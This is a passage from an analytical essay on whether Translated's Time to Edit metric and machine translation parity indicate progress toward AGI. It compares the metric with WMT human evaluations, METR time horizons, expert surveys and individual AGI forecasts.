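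The news site Futurism remarked lightly that a translation business would naturally measure AI's potential for singularity within its own part of the industry, and said it was "not totally convinced" by the forecast. It questioned the choice of measure but didn't suggest that the company had miscalculated or misreported anything.

Translated's interest in the claim doesn't make it false, and hardly anyone without a translation business could have collected this data. The company disclosed its filters and two of the possible confounds, which is why outsiders can criticise them. One of those filters, which excluded large customers, made the graph look less impressive. Translated also has a reason to want accurate times. Trombetti told Slator that the company adjusts its per-word pay according to how long the work really takes, so bad measurements would cost either the company or its translators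 money.

Translated's interest matters most where outsiders can't check its choices. The company published editing times when they made a striking graph and later promoted other measures. TTE may have levelled off, or it may have kept falling while the marketing department preferred a number that customers could compare with Google's. The company has been more open about its newer results. In its press release for Lara 3, Translated (2026) said it was publishing its full results on WMT 2025, a public translation benchmark, and the method for its production tests, so that other organisations could repeat the evaluations on their own texts. It has made no similar offer for the editing times, although it was still citing their linear decline to customers in September 2026.

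## Would parity in translation indicate general intelligence?

Even if the average editing time reaches one second per word, inferring AGI from it requires two more assumptions. The first is that equal editing time means machines translate as well as people. The second is that translating as well as people reveals something about intelligence in general.

### Is equal editing time parity?

Editing time is a sensible test for anyone who buys translations. If a professional can correct the machine's draft as quickly as a colleague's, the buyer loses little by starting with the machine's. But editing time doesn't measure how serious the errors are. Removing ten stray commas from one medical leaflet may take as long as correcting a wrong dose in another, and only the wrong dose could hurt a patient if the editor missed it.

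Researchers have mostly tested parity by asking people to judge finished translations. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018), Microsoft researchers said a machine reaches parity when there is no statistically significant difference between its quality scores and those of human translations, and that their system had done so. A weakness of this definition is that parity is easier to achieve on a small or noisy test, which is less likely to detect a significant difference.

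Microsoft's judges were bilingual crowd workers who scored one sentence at a time. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, gave a sample of the same translations to professional translators, who compared the human and machine versions both as single sentences and as whole articles. When the raters judged meaning, they preferred the machine's version 50% of the time for sentences but only 37% for articles. When they judged only the quality of the English, they preferred it 32% of the time for sentences and 22% for articles. One six-sentence article was about an app that the human translator consistently called "WeChat Move the Car". The machine translated each sentence separately and gave the app three different names, including "Twitter Move Car", an inconsistency that a rater could not notice from a single sentence.

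The Zurich experiment was small, with 55 articles and raters who often disagreed. But *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) reports a similar result for systems from 2020. Professional translators who marked individual errors ranked the human translations first by a large margin, and their rankings correlated poorly with the competition's usual ratings, some of which came from crowd workers. These findings favour Time to Edit in one respect, because translators who use Matecat are professionals working through a whole document, and they have to spend time correcting errors such as an app's name being translated inconsistently.

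### Where machines stood in 2025 and 2026

Those experiments tested systems that are long out of date. The best recent human evaluation comes from the 2025 round of WMT, the field's annual competition. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. The organisers deliberately chose difficult texts and supplied them as whole documents. For most language pairs, annotators marked the errors and then gave each passage a score out of 100.

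Human translations competed in 15 language pairs and reached the top group in only six. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, was level with or above the human translation in ten. The results varied a great deal between languages:

| Language pair | Human translation | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 |
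| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 |

Maasai counts as a win for the machine, although Kocmi and colleagues call translation into it "largely unusable". The human translation scores under 10 out of 100, so matching it isn't much of an achievement.

The outcome also seems to depend on who judges. According to the organisers' list of annotators, professional or experienced translators (in two cases alongside linguists) judged six of the 15 pairs, and the human translation reached the top group in five of them. A university's linguists, researchers and students or a paid crowd of bilingual speakers judged each of the other nine, and the human translation reached the top group in one. The comparison is this report's own, and it is rough because the languages also differ. For example, Icelandic and Estonian, which machines handle less well, both had professional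 judges. Still, it fits the pattern from 2018 and 2021. The choice of judges matters here because Trombetti defines the language singularity by the editing times of top professionals.

Closer inspection doesn't always favour the human translation. For English to Serbian, a machine translation researcher with experience as a translator found that the original annotators had missed nonexistent words and marked correct passages as errors. When the researcher re-annotated 40 documents, Gemini still beat the human translation, though the human version had slightly more passages that read exceptionally naturally. Editing time wouldn't reflect that advantage, since a dull but correct sentence needs no more editing than a very good one.

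Kocmi and colleagues also caution that WMT's human translations, though professional, may not get the extra checking that a published novel or a sworn legal translation would. The machines therefore matched ordinary professional work, which is a lower standard than the reviewed work of the best translators.

Systems have improved since then, and the tests have been made harder in response. The AI company Cohere's *North Small Translate* (2026) describes WMT's 2024 test as mostly "solved" and its 2026 test as much more difficult. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used an AI judge to evaluate the 2026 entries. The judge ranked a post-edited human translation above one that people had written from scratch. That might be because post-editing produces more polished text, or because AI judges penalise the freer choices that people make when they translate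 without a draft.

The best translation systems now arguably match ordinary professionals in many language pairs, at least when the client gives no special instructions.

### Three specialists, three answers

In 2023 Warner asked specialists how close machine translation was to human parity. Christopher Kurz of ENERCON thought parity was still a long way off, Olga Beregovaya of Smartling thought it was very close, and Konstantin Dranch, co-founder of the consultancy Custom.MT, thought it had already arrived for a few major languages.

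Dranch, Kurz and Beregovaya meant different things by parity. Dranch compared machine translation into Romance languages with the work of language learners, which is an easy standard to meet. Kurz had in mind a professional who has to follow a client's style guide and be right every time. Kurz said of machine translations, "Just because they're readable, does not mean that they are right," and argued that people should judge them by the standards they apply to human translators, instead of by measures designed for machines. This objection applies directly to TTE, which nobody uses to judge human translators. Beregovaya wanted to revisit the definition itself, because text can be accurate and fluent and still fail as advertising copy for another culture.

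Dranch's description has held up best. The WMT25 results, which Dranch helped to produce, show machines ahead in some languages and well behind in others. Kurz's main example is dated, since Translated says Lara 3 can work with style guides and glossaries, but the underlying complaint still has some force. FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* reports that AI models remained well behind human experts at following expert terminology in a competition on scientific texts in English and Turkish.

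### The case for a link with intelligence

The strongest reason to connect translation with intelligence is that words alone often don't determine the right translation. An example is the sentence "The piano wouldn't go through the door because it was too narrow." In French, "piano" is masculine and "door" is feminine, so the translator has to decide which one "it" refers to. Here it's the door, but if "narrow" becomes "wide", it's the piano, and the French pronoun changes. The translator has to know something about pianos and doors to choose the right pronoun, because grammar doesn't settle it.

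Trombetti still makes this argument. In Translated's *Where AI Began* (2026), he says translation was among the first practical problems that "forced machines to understand meaning, ambiguity, and context". TNW similarly noted that a translation system must model these complexities in two languages and link them, and called machine translation "a compelling barometer for AI progress".

The argument shows that good translation needs a lot of knowledge about the world, but not that it needs every ability that makes up general intelligence. Someone who translates a surgical manual has to know what a clamp is for, but doesn't have to be able to operate. The author has already done the surgery, proved the theorem or planned the campaign, and the translator's job is to convey the result in another language. A machine could be excellent at this and still be unable to carry out a long project of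 its own.

Press critics made the objection more briefly. PC Gamer doubted that progress in language could predict a singularity with "thousands of facets", and questioned whether understanding language indicates intelligence, joking that plenty of people understand language without being intelligent. A Popular Mechanics article, reproduced in the blog post *AI Can Hasten Human Singularity* (2025), said that skill with language doesn't necessarily make a machine intelligent, and that Trombetti's definition of singularity has the same problems as attempts to identify AGI. TNW only called the definition questionable. Sciencing's *We Have No Idea What Happens After Technological Singularity* made the point most clearly, saying that software that translated as well as a person would still be narrow AI, performing at a human level in its one job.

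These are assertions more than arguments, and a defender of Trombetti could reply that they are circular. If human-level translation required general intelligence, no narrow AI could achieve it. Whether one can is partly an empirical question, and there is now some evidence.

### Requires, correlates or predicts

Trombetti and Translated have at different times suggested three relationships between translation and general intelligence:

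- **Translation requires general intelligence.** Any machine that translates as well as a top professional must then be an AGI, and a single specialist system that did so without broad abilities would refute the claim.
- **Translation correlates with general intelligence.** More capable AI systems tend to translate better, although there may be exceptions.
- **Translation predicts general intelligence.** Progress in translation comes first, and its speed indicates how soon other abilities will follow.

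Translated's own product, Lara 3, is evidence against the claim that translation requires general intelligence. The company describes it as a language model trained exclusively for translation. In a blind test, Lara 3 scored 82% for accuracy, and two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 80% each, according to Translated. The company also says Lara 3 did the same work more than 23 times faster than Fable 5 and could translate almost four times as much for the same money. If translation required the full range of general intelligence, a cheaper model trained only to translate shouldn't be able to match general-purpose models.

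The two-point lead means little, because it comes from the company's own test and, if the five systems produced the 16,800 translations between them, its margin of error is also about two points. But the argument needs only a rough tie. A more serious problem is that the test included no human translations, so a defender of the forecast could say that Lara 3 hasn't reached the level at which general intelligence becomes necessary.

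WMT25 largely closes that gap. One entrant was Shy-hunyuan-MT, whose developers used automatic translation scores to train it. Annotators ranked it clearly above the human translation in six language pairs, including English to Czech and English to Russian. But from English to Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, it scored 1.7 out of 100, while the human translation scored 92.6. A system can evidently beat ordinary professionals in several languages without having anything like general intelligence. Anyone who argues that matching the best translators would require general intelligence needs to explain why the last few points of quality demand abilities that the rest did not.

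The claim that translation ability correlates with general intelligence is better supported. In *Hy-MT3*, Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026) tested dozens of models on translation, using other AI models as judges. Within Google's Gemma 4 family of general-purpose models, the average score rose from 53 for the smallest to 76 for the largest. Letting a model reason before answering usually helped too, and raised the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro from 86 to 92. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 also scored about 92 with reasoning, while Tencent's best specialist translation model scored 88.5 without it.

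General ability and translation ability tend to rise together among general-purpose models. That correlation doesn't help much in interpreting the TTE graph, because from 2018 most of the graph's data came from people editing the output of ModernMT, which only translates. A specialized system can improve through better translation data or better use of its users' corrections without any change in what AI can do elsewhere.

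Trombetti most often claims that progress in translation predicts progress in AI more broadly, and the best evidence for this is the Transformer. Researchers applied this design to translation in 2017, about one year before OpenAI used it in its GPT systems, not "many years" before, as TNW wrote. The Transformer is also a single example, and since then translation has often adopted methods from the rest of the field. By Translated's own account, the industry began adapting large language models for translation in 2022. Because translation borrows from the rest of the field in this way, it is poorly suited to giving advance warning of the field's progress.

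Nor has anyone shown how long other abilities take to follow a fall in editing time.

### Other ways of forecasting AGI

All methods of forecasting AGI have trouble connecting what they measure to general intelligence. Comparing TTE with three alternatives helps separate its particular faults from the ones all four methods share.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

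AIMultiple, a technology research firm, summarises several older surveys of researchers' expectations about AI. In 2018 Ross Gruetzemacher asked 165 experts when AI would be able to perform 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do, at least as well as an average person. Half expected this before 2068. In a 2019 survey of 32 experts, 45% expected AGI before 2060, 34% expected it later and 21% said it would never happen.

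Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, long put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%, a figure Sciencing repeats. In November 2026 he gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Sciencing reports that the physicist David Deutsch thinks AGI is far off because it is a different technology from today's AI.

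| | What it measures | Range of tasks | Public data | Uncertainty | Link to AGI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to Edit | Seconds per word spent correcting translations | One | A graph and a few rounded averages | An informal range of years | An appeal to unnamed researchers |
| METR's time horizons | Length of task a model completes half the time | Many, mostly in software | Results and analysis code, but not all the tasks | Confidence intervals | Indirect, through AI's ability to do AI research |
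| Surveys | Researchers' opinions | Up to nearly all paid work | Mostly summaries of answers | Spread of answers | Direct, but sensitive to wording |
| Individual forecasts | One person's judgement | Whatever that person's definition covers | Usually none | Sometimes a probability | Direct, but definitions differ |

TTE has some advantages here. It is measured on paid work for real clients, whereas METR gives models test tasks. It also has a natural end point, while no particular time horizon obviously amounts to AGI. And unlike opinions about the future, it records something that has happened.

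The main disadvantage of Trombetti's measure is that it covers a single task. METR's tasks are also narrow compared with everything people do, but they require a model to plan, notice its mistakes and keep working for hours, and these abilities seem closer to what separates current AI from AGI. The two measures also give very different impressions of how fast AI is improving. A doubling every 3.6 months in METR's measure is a tenfold increase each year, and nobody could have inferred that in 2022 from Trombetti's line, which fell by a fifth of a second per year.

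Surveys and personal forecasts at least address the right question, but people who answer it have often been wrong about the pace of AI. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most people had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments, missed by the most, along with the public. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined 90 billion dollars in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached 100 billion by July. AI experts were closer but still too cautious. Todd himself expected faster progress than most, but he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they had reached 94% by September.

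An early-sounding date is therefore not a good reason to dismiss Trombetti's forecast. Critics who dismissed it for that reason in 2023 trusted an intuition that has since proved unreliable. Todd did find that one group, the leaders of AI companies, was slightly too optimistic, and Trombetti's later promise of language singularity in 2025 fits that pattern.

Trombetti's original projection of about 2028 is now close to Legg's estimate, but this gives it little support. Legg's forecast is about a machine with broad abilities and Trombetti's trend line is about correcting translations, so both could come true in the same year without either being evidence for the other. Many unrelated trends will also reach some round number in 2028. Even if AGI arrives that year, showing that editing times predicted it would require a reason to expect the two to move together.
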